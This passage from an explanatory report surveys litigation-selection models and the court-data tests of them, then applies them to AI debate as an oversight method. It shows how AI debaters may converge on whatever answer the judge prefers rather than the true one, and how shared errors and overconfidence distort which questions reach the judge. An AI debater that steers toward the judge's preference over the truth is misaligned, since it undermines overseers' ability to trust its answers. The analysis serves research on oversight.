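| No inferences | The win rate reveals nothing about the legal standard or the people applying it | False |

The trial selection hypothesis does not depend on the details of this model. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) observe in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that every earlier model of litigation also implies some selection, and they construct a model that implies none.

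The fifty-percent bias hypothesis would matter most in practice, because it concerns real trials rather than a limiting case. Lee and Klerman prove it for any level of accuracy if the parties ignore how common different kinds of dispute are and the distribution of disputes is symmetric and logarithmically concave. Logarithmic concavity roughly means that the distribution has a single peak and thin tails. A normal curve is both symmetric and logarithmically concave, but neither property is enough alone.

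Priest and Klein thought real litigation was close to the limit. About 1% of American lawsuits went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled, but the actual settlement rate is about two-thirds.

They also set (C − S)/J at one third, because plaintiffs' lawyers commonly take a third of what the client wins. Klerman and Lee object that a lawyer who takes a third of a verdict also takes a third of a settlement. Under that arrangement a trial costs no more than a settlement, so the threshold is zero and any excess optimism leads to a trial.

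Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, reject the no inferences hypothesis because selection is only partial. Some disputes that are not right at the limit still go to trial, so the plaintiff win rate still depends on the law. Suppose the speed limit in the simplified example drops from 30 to 28 mph. If disputes within 5 mph of the limit go to trial, the plaintiff win rate rises from 28% to 37%, a change an observer could notice. If the range is 0.1 mph instead, the rate rises only from 49.5% to 49.7%.

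Lee and Klerman note that plaintiffs' win rate can fall instead of rising when the law shifts in their favor, if the parties predict outcomes very accurately and also know how common each kind of dispute is.

### When one side has more to lose

All of this assumes that the plaintiff gains exactly what the defendant loses, which is not always true. A manufacturer that loses a lawsuit over a faulty product also loses reputation, and other customers may use the verdict against it. In a patent case, the plaintiff may have more at stake, because it would lose its claims against everyone else if the court ruled the patent invalid.

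Lee and Klerman represent this by letting the plaintiff gain αJ when the defendant loses J. The condition for a trial becomes:

αPp − Pd > (C − S)/J

A manufacturer might stand to lose $200,000 in a case worth $100,000 to the plaintiff, with the same costs as before. Even a plaintiff who is certain of winning will settle for $85,000. The manufacturer will pay that much if it thinks its chance of losing is at least 35%, whereas a defendant with equal stakes would pay it only if the chance was at least 70%. The manufacturer therefore settles risky cases and takes safe ones to trial, so plaintiffs win fewer than half of the trials.

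If the plaintiff has enough more at stake than the defendant, they will go to trial even when they agree on the outcome. Suppose both sides are certain that a patent holder will win $100,000 from a competitor, and the verdict is worth another $50,000 to the patent holder as a warning to others. If a trial costs each side $15,000 more than settling, the patent holder wants at least $135,000 to settle, but the competitor will pay no more than $115,000. As predictions become exact, only such cases go to trial, and the plaintiff win rate approaches 100% even though the court makes no mistakes.

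### When one side knows more

In the Priest-Klein model, the parties don't tell each other what they know. Critics object that parties who did would often stop disagreeing. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same beliefs, and who each know what the other now thinks, can't keep disagreeing. By that argument every case would settle, which raises the question of whether AI debaters who read each other's arguments would also stop disagreeing.

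Lee and Klerman give two replies. Litigants may have no reason to reveal their estimates honestly, and they may have started with different beliefs.

The rival account begins with the first of these replies. A surgeon who is sued often knows better than the patient whether the operation went wrong, and would not say so. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, studied how such private knowledge can prevent a settlement. In Bebchuk's model, only the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Economists call this a screening model because the demand sorts defendants into those who accept and those who refuse.

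Suppose that defendants' chances of losing are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that the stakes and costs are the same as in the driver's case. The plaintiff's best demand turns out to be $85,000. A defendant with at least a 70% chance of losing does better to pay it, and one with a smaller chance does better to refuse. The result is:

- 30% of cases settle, and plaintiffs would have won 85% of these at trial.
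- 70% of cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win 35% of them.
- If every case had gone to trial, plaintiffs would have won 50%.

The cases that go to trial tend to favour the informed side. They include the most one-sided cases, which settle in the Priest-Klein model, because an informed defendant who is sure to win always refuses to pay. If instead the plaintiff is informed and the defendant makes the offer, plaintiffs with strong cases refuse it, so plaintiffs win more often at trial than they would if every case were tried.

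In a signalling model, the side with private information makes the offer. In Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's 1986 version, the plaintiff knows how large the damages are. A large demand suggests a strong case, but it might be a bluff, so defendants refuse large demands more often than small ones. A plaintiff with a weak case has little to gain from a trial and so asks for less. Stronger cases therefore go to trial more often, though there is no sharp cut-off between the cases that settle and those that don't. Klerman and Lee's 2014 article adapts the model to cases in which the plaintiff has private information about the chance of winning, and the pattern is the same.

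In *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Hylton (1993) predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants are usually better informed, more than half where plaintiffs are, and about half where neither side has the advantage.

*An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton, 2000) later added people's choice of whether to obey the rule and the possibility that courts make mistakes. The defendant knows whether he took proper care, but the plaintiff does not. Defendants who did not take proper care are more likely to settle, so careful defendants are overrepresented at trial. If everyone obeyed the rule, or nobody did, the plaintiff would already know whether the defendant had taken care, and every case would settle.

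Settlements can raise the share of plaintiffs' victories that are mistakes, even if the court's accuracy stays the same. Suppose half of all defendants broke the rule, and the court decides 10% of cases wrongly whichever side deserves to win. If every case went to trial, plaintiffs would win 50 of every 100, and 5 of those 50 verdicts would be wrong. If settlements leave 20 defendants who broke the rule and 80 who didn't among every 100 on trial, plaintiffs win 26 cases, and 8 of those verdicts are wrong. The share of plaintiffs' victories that are mistakes rises from 10% to 31%.

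Hylton also shows that if courts start to find careful defendants liable more often, the plaintiff win rate may fall. The change can lead careless defendants to settle more often, so careful defendants make up an even larger share of those who go to trial.

Hylton's prediction that better-informed defendants win most trials describes a tendency, with exceptions. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, proved that the win rate at trial can take any value in a simple model of this kind, and that the settled cases could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial.

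An example with two kinds of defendant shows how the win rate can vary. Suppose 80% of defendants have an 80% chance of losing, and the rest have a 60% chance. With the same stakes and costs as before, the plaintiff does best to demand $95,000, which only the first group will pay. Plaintiffs then win 60% of trials, even though the defendants are better informed. If the two chances are 40% and 20% instead, plaintiffs win 20% of trials. In both versions, plaintiffs win a smaller share of trials than they would if every case were tried, and this prediction is firmer than any particular win rate.

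Gelbach (2016) shows that Shavell's model can be rewritten as a generalised version of the Priest-Klein model, so the win rate can take any value under the Landes-Posner-Gould condition too. The 50% limit depends on the further assumption that both sides estimate the same fact with errors of the same size.

### When both sides know something

In most lawsuits each side has some of the evidence. Klerman and colleagues give the example of an employee who sues for discrimination after losing her job. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with others'. Each also knows something about the subject the other knows better, so their estimates tend to be correlated. Klerman and colleagues keep the Priest-Klein model's line of facts and random errors, and add explicit rules for bargaining.

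Under one rule, the plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A plaintiff with a weak case can ask for roughly what a trial would cost the defendant, and every defendant will pay it, so the weakest cases settle. The strongest cases settle too, because both sides can see how strong they are. The cases that go to trial are fairly close but lean toward the plaintiff.

When a trial costs each side a third of the amount in dispute and the court makes no mistakes, Klerman and colleagues calculate an outcome in which plaintiffs win 68% of trials if the plaintiff makes the settlement offer. This figure does not move toward 50% as the parties' estimates become more exact. If the defendant makes the offer, plaintiffs win 32%. The win rate is 50% only if each side is equally likely to make the offer.

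Under another rule, each side gives a secret figure to a neutral third party. If the plaintiff's demand is no higher than the defendant's offer, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise they go to trial. When both sides bargain equally hard, close cases go to trial and the win rate is again 50% in the limit.

But the same rule allows other stable outcomes. An obstinate plaintiff might demand the same large sum regardless of the evidence. Defendants then pay when their own evidence looks bad and go to trial when it looks good. If the court makes no mistakes, the win rate at trial for such plaintiffs approaches zero. The fifty-percent limit therefore holds in this more realistic model only if neither side has a bargaining advantage.

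Klerman and colleagues also let the court make mistakes, which separates the win rate from judge accuracy more clearly than the original model can. Suppose both sides bargain equally hard and their estimates are nearly exact, so half of the plaintiffs on trial deserve to win:

| Court's mistakes | Plaintiff win rate | Court accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Decides a third of cases wrongly, whichever side deserves to win | 50% | 67% |
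| Finds a third of careful defendants liable, but makes no other mistakes | 67% | 83% |

The win rate changes in the last row because the errors all favour one side, and the court in that row is more accurate than the one above it.

### What each model predicts about the tried cases

| Model | Disputes most likely to reach trial | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Priest-Klein, equal stakes | Close ones | Approaches 50% as predictions become exact |
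| Priest-Klein, defendant has more at stake | Fairly close ones that favour the defendant | Below 50% in the limit |
| Priest-Klein, plaintiff has more at stake | Fairly close ones that favour the plaintiff, or all sure wins if the difference is large | Above 50% in the limit, and up to 100% |
| Screening or signalling, defendant informed | Those the defendant is most likely to win | Lower than if every dispute went to trial |
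| Screening or signalling, plaintiff informed | Those the plaintiff is most likely to win | Higher than if every dispute went to trial |
| Both informed, one side makes the only offer | Fairly close ones that favour the side making the offer | Favours the side making the offer |
| Both informed and bargaining equally hard | Close ones | 50% in the limit, if the court errs equally in both directions |
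| Both informed, one side obstinate | Those that favour the other side | Favours the other side |

The screening and signalling models represent a case as a probability of winning, with no underlying fact that makes one verdict right. They can explain who wins at trial, but judge accuracy is undefined unless one adds a standard of correctness, as Hylton does.

The win rate alone can't show which model applies. Plaintiffs might win 35% of trials because defendants have better information, because defendants have more to lose, or because most plaintiffs have weak cases and the parties predict the outcomes too poorly to settle them.

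*Toward a taxonomy of disputes* estimates trial rates and win rates together from the decision standard, the parties' uncertainty and the difference in their stakes.

The two main accounts differ most when trials are rare. According to *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, if trials result from different guesses, the plaintiff win rate should move toward 50% as the share of cases tried falls. If trials result from private information, the rate should move toward 0% or 100%, because informed parties go to trial only when they expect to win. In the simplified speeding example, plaintiffs win 45% of trials when 10% of disputes are tried. In the screening example, if only the 10% of defendants with the strongest cases refused to settle, plaintiffs would win 5% of trials.

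## What tests on court data found

Models of litigation describe all disputes, but court records contain verdicts only for cases that went to trial. To test whether settled cases differ from tried ones, researchers need another way to judge who deserved to win the settled cases. A few have found one, but most have had only the win rate at trial, and several models can account for almost any win rate.

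Klerman and Lee point out two further difficulties with testing the fifty-percent limit hypothesis. There are no trials left to observe at the limit, and researchers seldom know whether the stakes in a particular case are equal. Researchers usually make an assumption about a whole category of cases, for example that doctors accused of malpractice have more at stake than their patients because a verdict could damage the doctor's reputation.

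### How many cases settle

The settlement rate gives a rough idea of how close real courts are to the limit. Priest and Klein's figure of 99% was much too high, but the true rate is hard to establish because court records often don't show why a case ended.

In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017), Helland, Klerman and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers as the most careful study of settlement rates. Eisenberg and Lanvers estimated rates of 57.7% and 71.6% in two federal districts. The court records mark only about 22% of cases as settled, and Eisenberg and Lanvers inferred the other settlements from voluntary dismissals. But plaintiffs who give up may also dismiss their cases voluntarily. Eisenberg and Lanvers counted less than 1% of cases as abandoned, which Helland and colleagues consider unrealistically low, so the true settlement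 rates were probably lower than these estimates.

New York has better records. Since 1957, its courts have required most lawyers who work for a share of the client's winnings to file a closing statement for every case, including those the client abandons. The statement gives the outcome, the amount and the lawyer's fee. In Manhattan and the Bronx, 84% of these cases settled between 2004 and 2013.

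The lawyer's fee was almost always one third of what remained after expenses. Since most of the cases settled, this supports Klerman and Lee's objection to how Priest and Klein estimated the cost of a trial.

Many lawyers and scholars still repeat that 95% of cases settle. Helland and colleagues suspect this figure comes from misreading H. Laurence Ross's study of car insurance claims. In that study, 4% of claims went to trial, but another 32% ended with neither a trial nor a payment, so about 64% settled.

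*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figure, classifying 34% of 102,721 American civil cases as settled. It counts a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if the court record shows only a dismissal, so its figure is too low, whereas Eisenberg and Lanvers's is too high.

| Cases | Settlement rate | Main problem with the figure |
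|---|---|---|
| US lawsuits (Priest and Klein) | 99% | Treats every case without a trial as settled |
| Two federal districts (Eisenberg and Lanvers) | 57.7% and 71.6% | Includes some abandoned cases |
| Car insurance claims (Ross) | About 64% | Covers insurance claims, not only lawsuits |
| New York contingent-fee cases (Helland and colleagues) | 84% | Covers one kind of case in one city |
| Civil cases in 12 states (Lera and colleagues) | 34% | Misses settlements recorded as dismissals |

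### Doctors review malpractice claims

Klerman and Lee regard a study of medical malpractice claims as perhaps the best test of the trial selection hypothesis. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) took a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. For each claim, a doctor read the insurer's file and the medical records, then rated on a six-point scale how likely it was that a medical error had harmed the patient. Doctors rated both settled and tried claims, so the study has a measure of merit that doesn't depend on a verdict.

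The reviewers reached a judgment on 1,404 claims that involved an injury:

| | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 889 | 515 |
| Went to a trial verdict | 91 (10%) | 117 (23%) |
| Plaintiff won the trial | 39 of 91 (43%) | 11 of 117 (9%) |
| Plaintiff received payment out of court | 614 of 798 (77%) | 134 of 398 (34%) |

Malpractice claims without an error were more than twice as likely to go to trial as claims with one. Errors were present in 63% of all claims but only 44% of those that went to trial. Someone who looked only at the trials would wrongly conclude that most malpractice claims lack merit.

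The main weakness is that the reviewers could see how each claim had ended. Studdert and colleagues told them to ignore this, but the reviewers may still have been more likely to find an error where the insurer had paid. Plaintiffs received payment in 61% of the claims resolved out of court but won only 21% of verdicts (the figures in the table give 24%). This bias would therefore make the tried claims look weaker than they were and exaggerate the selection.

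Disagreement between reviewers is a smaller worry. A second doctor re-examined a tenth of the files without knowing the first doctor's answer. Their agreement on whether an error had occurred was moderate, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). When Studdert and colleagues left out the close calls, kappa rose to 0.80, and the differences between the two groups of claims hardly changed.

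Patients harmed by an error lost 57% of their trials. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, analysed the same files and found that going to a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. They take this as a sign that such patients do badly in front of juries. Selection may partly explain the losses. If insurers settle claims with strong evidence of error, juries mostly see claims where the evidence is weak or disputed. The low success rate at trial doesn't show how juries would have decided the claims that settled.

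Studdert and colleagues cite research showing that most patients injured through negligence never sue, so even a complete set of insurance claims is a selected sample of medical errors.

### Juries that ruled on settled cases

In thirteenth-century England, courts gave verdicts even after the parties had settled. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, used English criminal cases from 1239 to 1263. Victims or their relatives prosecuted much of the crime themselves. They brought a case in the county court within weeks, but usually waited several years for royal judges to arrive and hold the trial. In the meantime, they could settle with the accused or drop the case.

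From 1239 the judges often sent the accused to a jury anyway. The jury could manage without a prosecutor because its members were local men whom the court expected to know the facts already.

In 1247, for example, a man called John accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him after he caught them fishing without permission. They settled, and John told the judges that he did not want to prosecute. The jurors reported the settlement, then said that Ivo had struck John on the head with a hatchet, dragged him to Ivo's house and framed him for theft. Ivo had to promise the king a fine of 40 marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

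Klerman compared the verdicts in three groups of cases. "Partly guilty" means the jury convicted the accused of a lesser offence or of only some of the charges.

| How the prosecution ended | Verdicts | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor dropped it | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| The parties settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| The prosecutor took it to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

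Klerman and Lee's 2025 review swaps two of these figures, reporting 82% guilty in litigated cases and 37% in settled ones. The original study's figures support the review's later remark that prosecutors had a low win rate at trial.

Weak cases mostly dropped out when prosecutors abandoned them, and strong ones when the parties settled. The cases left for trial were more mixed, and many more of them ended in partial verdicts, in which neither side was completely right.

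Juries convicted in 56% of the litigated theft cases, while the conviction rate in settled theft cases was 75%. Selection therefore worked in the direction the Priest-Klein model predicts if the accused has more at stake. But the model also predicts a conviction rate below one half at trial under that condition, so a researcher who saw only the trials would conclude that the model had failed.

Klerman explains that many defendants settled because they did not expect a jury to rule on their case anyway. The policy was new and unannounced, and judges visited each county only every few years. Even in the 1250s, judges obtained verdicts in only about 60% of the cases that prosecutors did not pursue. Juries convicted more often in settled cases both before and after people had time to learn of the policy. They found the accused guilty as charged in 87% of settled and 44% of litigated cases up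 to 1249, and in 73% and 31% after that.

Missing verdicts are a more serious problem. The records contain no verdict for 68 of the 128 cases known to have settled. If the accused was innocent in all 68, then 38% of the accused in settled cases would have been guilty as charged, almost the same share as in litigated cases. Klerman thinks this is unlikely, because the clerks recorded innocent verdicts carefully when prosecutors dropped a case. Another 100 cases ended without a prosecution, but the records don't show whether the parties settled.

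Jurors might also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this inference would make sense only if guilty defendants were more likely to settle, which is itself a selection effect. Historians of the medieval jury would instead expect jurors to protect defendants who had settled, because royal judges treated settlement more harshly than the local population did.

The results fit two of the competing theories, unequal stakes and unequal information. The accused had more to lose, because fines went to the king and a successful prosecutor received no money. The accused was also often better informed, having witnessed the crime and being of similar social rank to the jurors. Either difference would lead guilty defendants to settle. Malpractice claims are ambiguous in the same way, since doctors have reputations to protect and also know more than patients about what happened.

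The trial rate fits the Priest-Klein model less well. By Klerman's best estimate, 47% of the cases that prosecutors did not drop went to trial, far more than the model predicts if a trial costs more than a settlement. Settling may have cost more than a trial in these courts, because judges could fine those who settled and few people paid for lawyers.

In AI debate, the equivalent of these verdicts would be rulings on questions the debaters agree about. A developer can obtain such rulings by deliberately sending some of those questions to the judge.

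### Tests that compare sums of money

Settled cases usually have no verdict, but they do have a settlement amount. In their 2018 article on selection, Helland and colleagues used the New York closing statements to compare these amounts with what plaintiffs could expect at trial. They multiplied the damages that courts awarded by plaintiffs' overall chance of winning. The result was almost identical to the average settlement, and the two sets of figures also had very similar distributions. One possible explanation is that there was little or no selection.

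The result was very different for the malpractice claims, where cases that went to trial were worth much less than those that settled. The average payment out of court was $462,099. Plaintiffs won only 21% of verdicts and received $799,365 on average when they won, so a trial was worth about $168,000 on average.

Selection may therefore be strong in some areas of law and weak in others. The New York comparison could also miss some selection. A case with a 90% chance of winning $100,000 and a case with a 30% chance of winning $300,000 are both worth $90,000 on average. If one kind tended to settle and the other to go to trial, the average amounts would match even though plaintiffs in the two groups had very different chances of winning.

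Klerman and Lee also describe a study of US tax court cases by Leandra Lederman (1999), which found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. The standard condition for a trial predicts this if costs don't rise in proportion to the stakes. If the speeding driver's case had been worth $1 million instead of $100,000, with the same costs, a trial would have required a gap of 3 percentage points between the two sides' predictions instead of 30. Lederman's data show that tried tax cases differ from settled ones, but not which side deserved to win the settled ones.

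The trial selection hypothesis has good support overall. The two studies that measured the merits of settled cases, one by medical review and one by jury verdict, both found large differences. They cover very different courts and have different weaknesses. Klerman and Lee know of almost no evidence against the hypothesis apart from the New York comparison.

### Measuring uncertainty directly

Theories of litigation attribute trials to the parties' uncertainty about the result. Researchers have usually had to infer that uncertainty from how many cases go to trial and who wins, but Lera and colleagues estimated it from court documents. Their data cover cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts in 12 US states. They trained a statistical model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. After each new document in a case, the model used only the record so far to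 estimate the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it was this confident for only about one document in twenty.

Lera and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a forecast by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. A forecast that gives one outcome a probability of 100% has an entropy of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% give about 0.80, and three equal probabilities give about 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes.

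Settlement was most common when forecast uncertainty was low to intermediate, where more than half of the documents came from cases that settled. The share was about a quarter among documents with the most certain forecasts and about a third among those with the least certain.

The decline at the uncertain end fits the Priest-Klein model, since the two sides can disagree more when the result is hard to predict. But the model also predicts that the clearest cases settle most readily, and they did not. Lera and colleagues suggest that nobody really contests many of these cases. A defendant who is sure to lose may fail to respond, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. Bargaining models assume that both sides contest the case, and a debater who concedes at once in AI debate would break the same assumption.

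Part of the pattern follows from how Lera and colleagues measure uncertainty. The model rarely gave settlement a high probability, so its very certain forecasts were nearly all of a win or a loss. A forecast with maximum entropy gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, so about a third of those cases should settle whatever the reason. The researchers therefore treat their explanations as hypotheses and suggest repeating the analysis with a forecast that leaves settlement out.

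The study also groups trials together with other court decisions, such as dismissals, so it can't show directly which disputes reach a trial.

A second finding does show selection during a case. The average entropy, which is higher when cases are harder to predict, was about 0.77 for documents filed early and 0.88 for those filed late. But when Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same final length, the average stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. The overall average rose because the easy cases ended early and the late documents came from cases that had been hard to predict from the start, not because individual cases became harder.

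### Is the win rate near one half?

Many researchers have checked whether plaintiffs win half of all trials. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all of them found a different rate. The studies they list include Eisenberg's *Testing the Selection Effect* (1990) and a 2021 study by Yun-chien Chang and William Hubbard of a court system where few cases settle.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. If many cases go to trial, the parties' predictions are probably far from exact, and the limit hypothesis then makes no prediction about the win rate. Chang and Hubbard's setting is an especially clear example. Unequal stakes could also explain a rate other than 50%, and Priest and Klein themselves used them to explain many of the exceptions in their data from Cook County, Illinois. But because unequal stakes can account for any exception, they make the 50% prediction hard to refute.

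A better test is whether the win rate moves toward 50% as trials become rarer. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates with win rates across types of case and across judges. In Klerman and Lee's summary of the results, where only about 10% of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials. Where trials were more common, the win rate was often far from 50%. They consider this evidence for the limit hypothesis, reasoning that trials are rare where the parties predict outcomes well. However, high trial costs could also make trials rare.

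Waldfogel then used the Priest-Klein model to estimate what the data could not show directly. The estimates suggest that plaintiffs have more at stake than defendants in contract and property cases, while defendants have more at stake in tort cases (claims for injury or other harm). They also suggest that outcomes are most uncertain in tort cases. All of these estimates depend on the model being accurate. Lera and colleagues, however, found that tort cases were the easiest to predict. They point out that the two studies measure different things, since Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reach trial, while they forecast the outcomes of all filed cases from the public record.

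*Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel) uses the same relationship between trial rates and win rates to compare the two main explanations for why cases go to trial. One is that the two sides predict different outcomes, and the other is that one side has information the other lacks. The paper reports that win rates move toward 50 percent as trials become rarer, which fits differing predictions better than private information.

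Private information did seem to matter before trial. When judges decided cases at that stage, one side won most of them. Waldfogel argues that these rulings, along with settlements, remove both the likely winners and the likely losers, leaving a more balanced group for trial. In the medieval cases, prosecutors similarly dropped the weak cases and settled the strong ones.

Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller (1996) compared many types of case and tested several possible reasons at once for why win rates differ from 50%. According to Klerman and Lee, the plaintiff win rate was 3.8 percent lower when the defendant had more at stake. The asymmetric stakes hypothesis predicts a lower rate in such cases, but the effect is small and of borderline statistical significance. Most of the other causes they tested had clearer effects. These included one side having better information, disputes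 over the amount of damages instead of who was at fault, and lawyers whose interests differed from their clients'.

The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is that the win rate at trial is closer to one half than it would be if every dispute were tried. Testing it requires information about settled cases, and the malpractice data allow a rough check. Plaintiffs won 43% of the tried claims that involved an error and 9% of the others. At those rates, they would have won about 31% of all 1,404 claims if every claim had been tried. They actually won 24% of the trials in that group, which is further from one half. The gap would be larger if, as seems likely, the settled claims had stronger evidence than the tried ones.

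In the medieval cases, whether the prosecutor's win rate was closer to 50% at trial than across all cases depends on what counts as a win. Juries found the accused guilty as charged in 52% of settled and litigated cases combined and in 37% of litigated cases alone, so the rate at trial was further from 50%. If partial verdicts also count as wins, the rates are 75% and 67%, so the rate at trial was closer. Neither set of data is a fair test, because the hypothesis assumes equal stakes and the defendants in both probably had more to lose.

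The 50% prediction therefore has only weak support. Waldfogel's results are the best evidence for it, but they apply only where trials are rare. There is little reason to expect a 50% win rate in a court where a third of cases don't settle, or in an AI debate where a large share of questions reach the judge.

### What a change in the win rate can reveal

Priest and Klein also thought that one can't infer anything about the quality of the cases or the law from the win rate at trial. Klerman and Lee know of only one study designed to test this, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue's 1995 study of employment discrimination cases during recessions. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones, so Siegelman and Donohue expected more of them to sue over weak claims. If selection were as strong as Priest and Klein believed, the parties would settle the additional weak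 cases and the win rate at trial would stay the same. The win rate fell, which suggests that some of the additional weak cases reached trial.

The test depends on the assumption that recessions bring weaker claims. Recessions may also raise the stakes, because a worker who stays unemployed longer can claim more lost pay. Higher stakes bring more disputes to trial, and that alone could change the win rate.

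Klerman and Lee cite other studies showing that a judge's race or gender, or the president who appointed the judge, affects how cases turn out. If selection always cancelled out differences between judges, these effects would not be visible.

A change in the win rate can thus be informative, but it doesn't show what caused the change. In the recession study, plaintiffs won less often even though nothing suggests that judges or juries had begun to decide cases differently. Similarly, if one side of an AI debate started to win less often, a developer couldn't tell from the win rate alone whether the judge or the mix of disputed questions had changed.

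## What makes AI debaters disagree

AI debaters differ from litigants on every factor that economists use to explain why disputes go to trial, and the developer who writes the debate rules controls several of these factors.

| | Litigants | AI debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting the verdict | Each side makes its own | Often shared, because both sides are the same model |
| Cost of a verdict | Lawyers' fees and time | None, unless the developer adds one |
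| Stakes | Often unequal | Equal under a zero-sum reward |
| Private information | Common | Less common, since both usually see the same material |
| Way to settle | Both sides must accept a sum | One debater can end the dispute alone by giving the other's answer |

### When a verdict costs nothing

In the Priest-Klein model, two sides go to trial only if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, which depends on the extra cost of a trial. AI debaters have no such costs. A full debate using Claude Opus models cost Elasky and colleagues about $1.55 per puzzle, but developers pay this, and it doesn't affect the debaters' rewards. The threshold is therefore zero, and any excess optimism is enough to cause a dispute.

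Suppose the winner of a debate receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0, and both debaters expect Alice to win 70% of the time. If they could settle by splitting the reward instead of going to the judge, Alice would refuse less than 0.7 and Bob would refuse less than 0.3. Those amounts add up to the whole reward, so neither can gain by settling. If the developer subtracted 0.1 from each debater's reward when the judge gave a verdict, both would gain from any split that gave Alice between 0.6 and 0.8.

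In practice, AI debaters can't split a reward. They can avoid a dispute only by conceding or by giving the same answer. Conceding normally means losing, so a debater with any chance of winning does better to carry on. Giving the same answer can pay if the rules treat it as a draw. Suppose a draw is worth 0.5 to each debater, and the judge prefers answer X to answer Y 80% of the time:

| | Bob says X | Bob says Y |
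|---|---|---|
| Alice says X | 0.5 each | Alice 0.8, Bob 0.2 |
| Alice says Y | Alice 0.2, Bob 0.8 | 0.5 each |

Alice does better by answering X, whatever Bob says, and the same is true for Bob. So they both answer X, and the judge has nothing to decide. X is the answer the judge would probably choose, whether or not it is true.

A zero-sum reward gives both debaters an equal stake in winning, but a model may bring other tendencies from its earlier training. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who couldn't program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped it partly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading models in 2024, to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Even when debaters are assigned opposing sides, an easy question may not produce a real dispute.

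### Two debaters, one model

Priest and Klein assumed that each side has its own random error. But two AI debaters are often copies of one model with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they tend to make the same mistakes.

If both errors have standard deviation σ and the correlation between them is ρ, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ at 5 mph, as in the speeding example:

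| Correlation between errors | Typical error of each side | Typical gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 mph | 7.1 mph |
| 0.5 | 5 mph | 5.0 mph |
| 0.9 | 5 mph | 2.2 mph |
| 1 | 5 mph | 0 mph |

The two sides disagree less as their errors become more correlated, but neither becomes more accurate. Rare disputes between copies of one AI model may therefore mean only that both make the same mistakes, whereas in the litigation model they are a sign that both sides predict well.

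Agreement between debaters is weak evidence of truth when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each debater answers 80% of two-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions and are wrong on about 6% of those. If their errors are identical, they agree on every question and are wrong on 20% of them, as often as one debater alone.

Unlike a surgeon and a patient, copies of a model that read the same question have little private information. But a model's output is partly random, so one copy may notice a flaw that the other missed.

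### Both sides expect to win

Two copies of one model might be expected to agree about which of them is winning, but Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that they do not. Ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debated six policy motions with assigned sides. After each of three speeches, a debater stated its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates under each of four conditions:

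| Debaters | Average confidence after first speech | After last speech | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that could see each other's figures | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The two debaters' chances of winning should add up to 100%. When the debaters were different models, their predictions added up to about 146% after the first speech and 167% after the last, so the gap between them grew from 46 to 67 points. A gap of 30 points was enough for a trial in the driver's lawsuit, so the average pair of different models would have gone to trial even with a litigant's costs.

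Aumann's theorem raises the question of whether debaters who read each other's arguments would stop disagreeing. These results also suggest that they would not, because the models became more confident as they read more of the other side's case, and showing them each other's figures made almost no difference.

Overconfidence should increase the number of disputes, though this is an inference, because Prasad and Nguyen gave the debaters no way to settle. If a draw earns half the reward, a debater that judges its chances correctly will defend a separate answer only when it has at least an even chance of winning. One that overrates its chances by 14 points, as the copies did after their first speech, will defend a separate answer when its real chance is as low as 36%. The judge would then see some fairly one-sided questions as well as close ones, so the judged questions would be more like the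 full set.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the motions had no correct answers and a model's stated confidence may not determine whether it would concede. The size also depends on the prompt. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider how the opponent could win, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% during the debate.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

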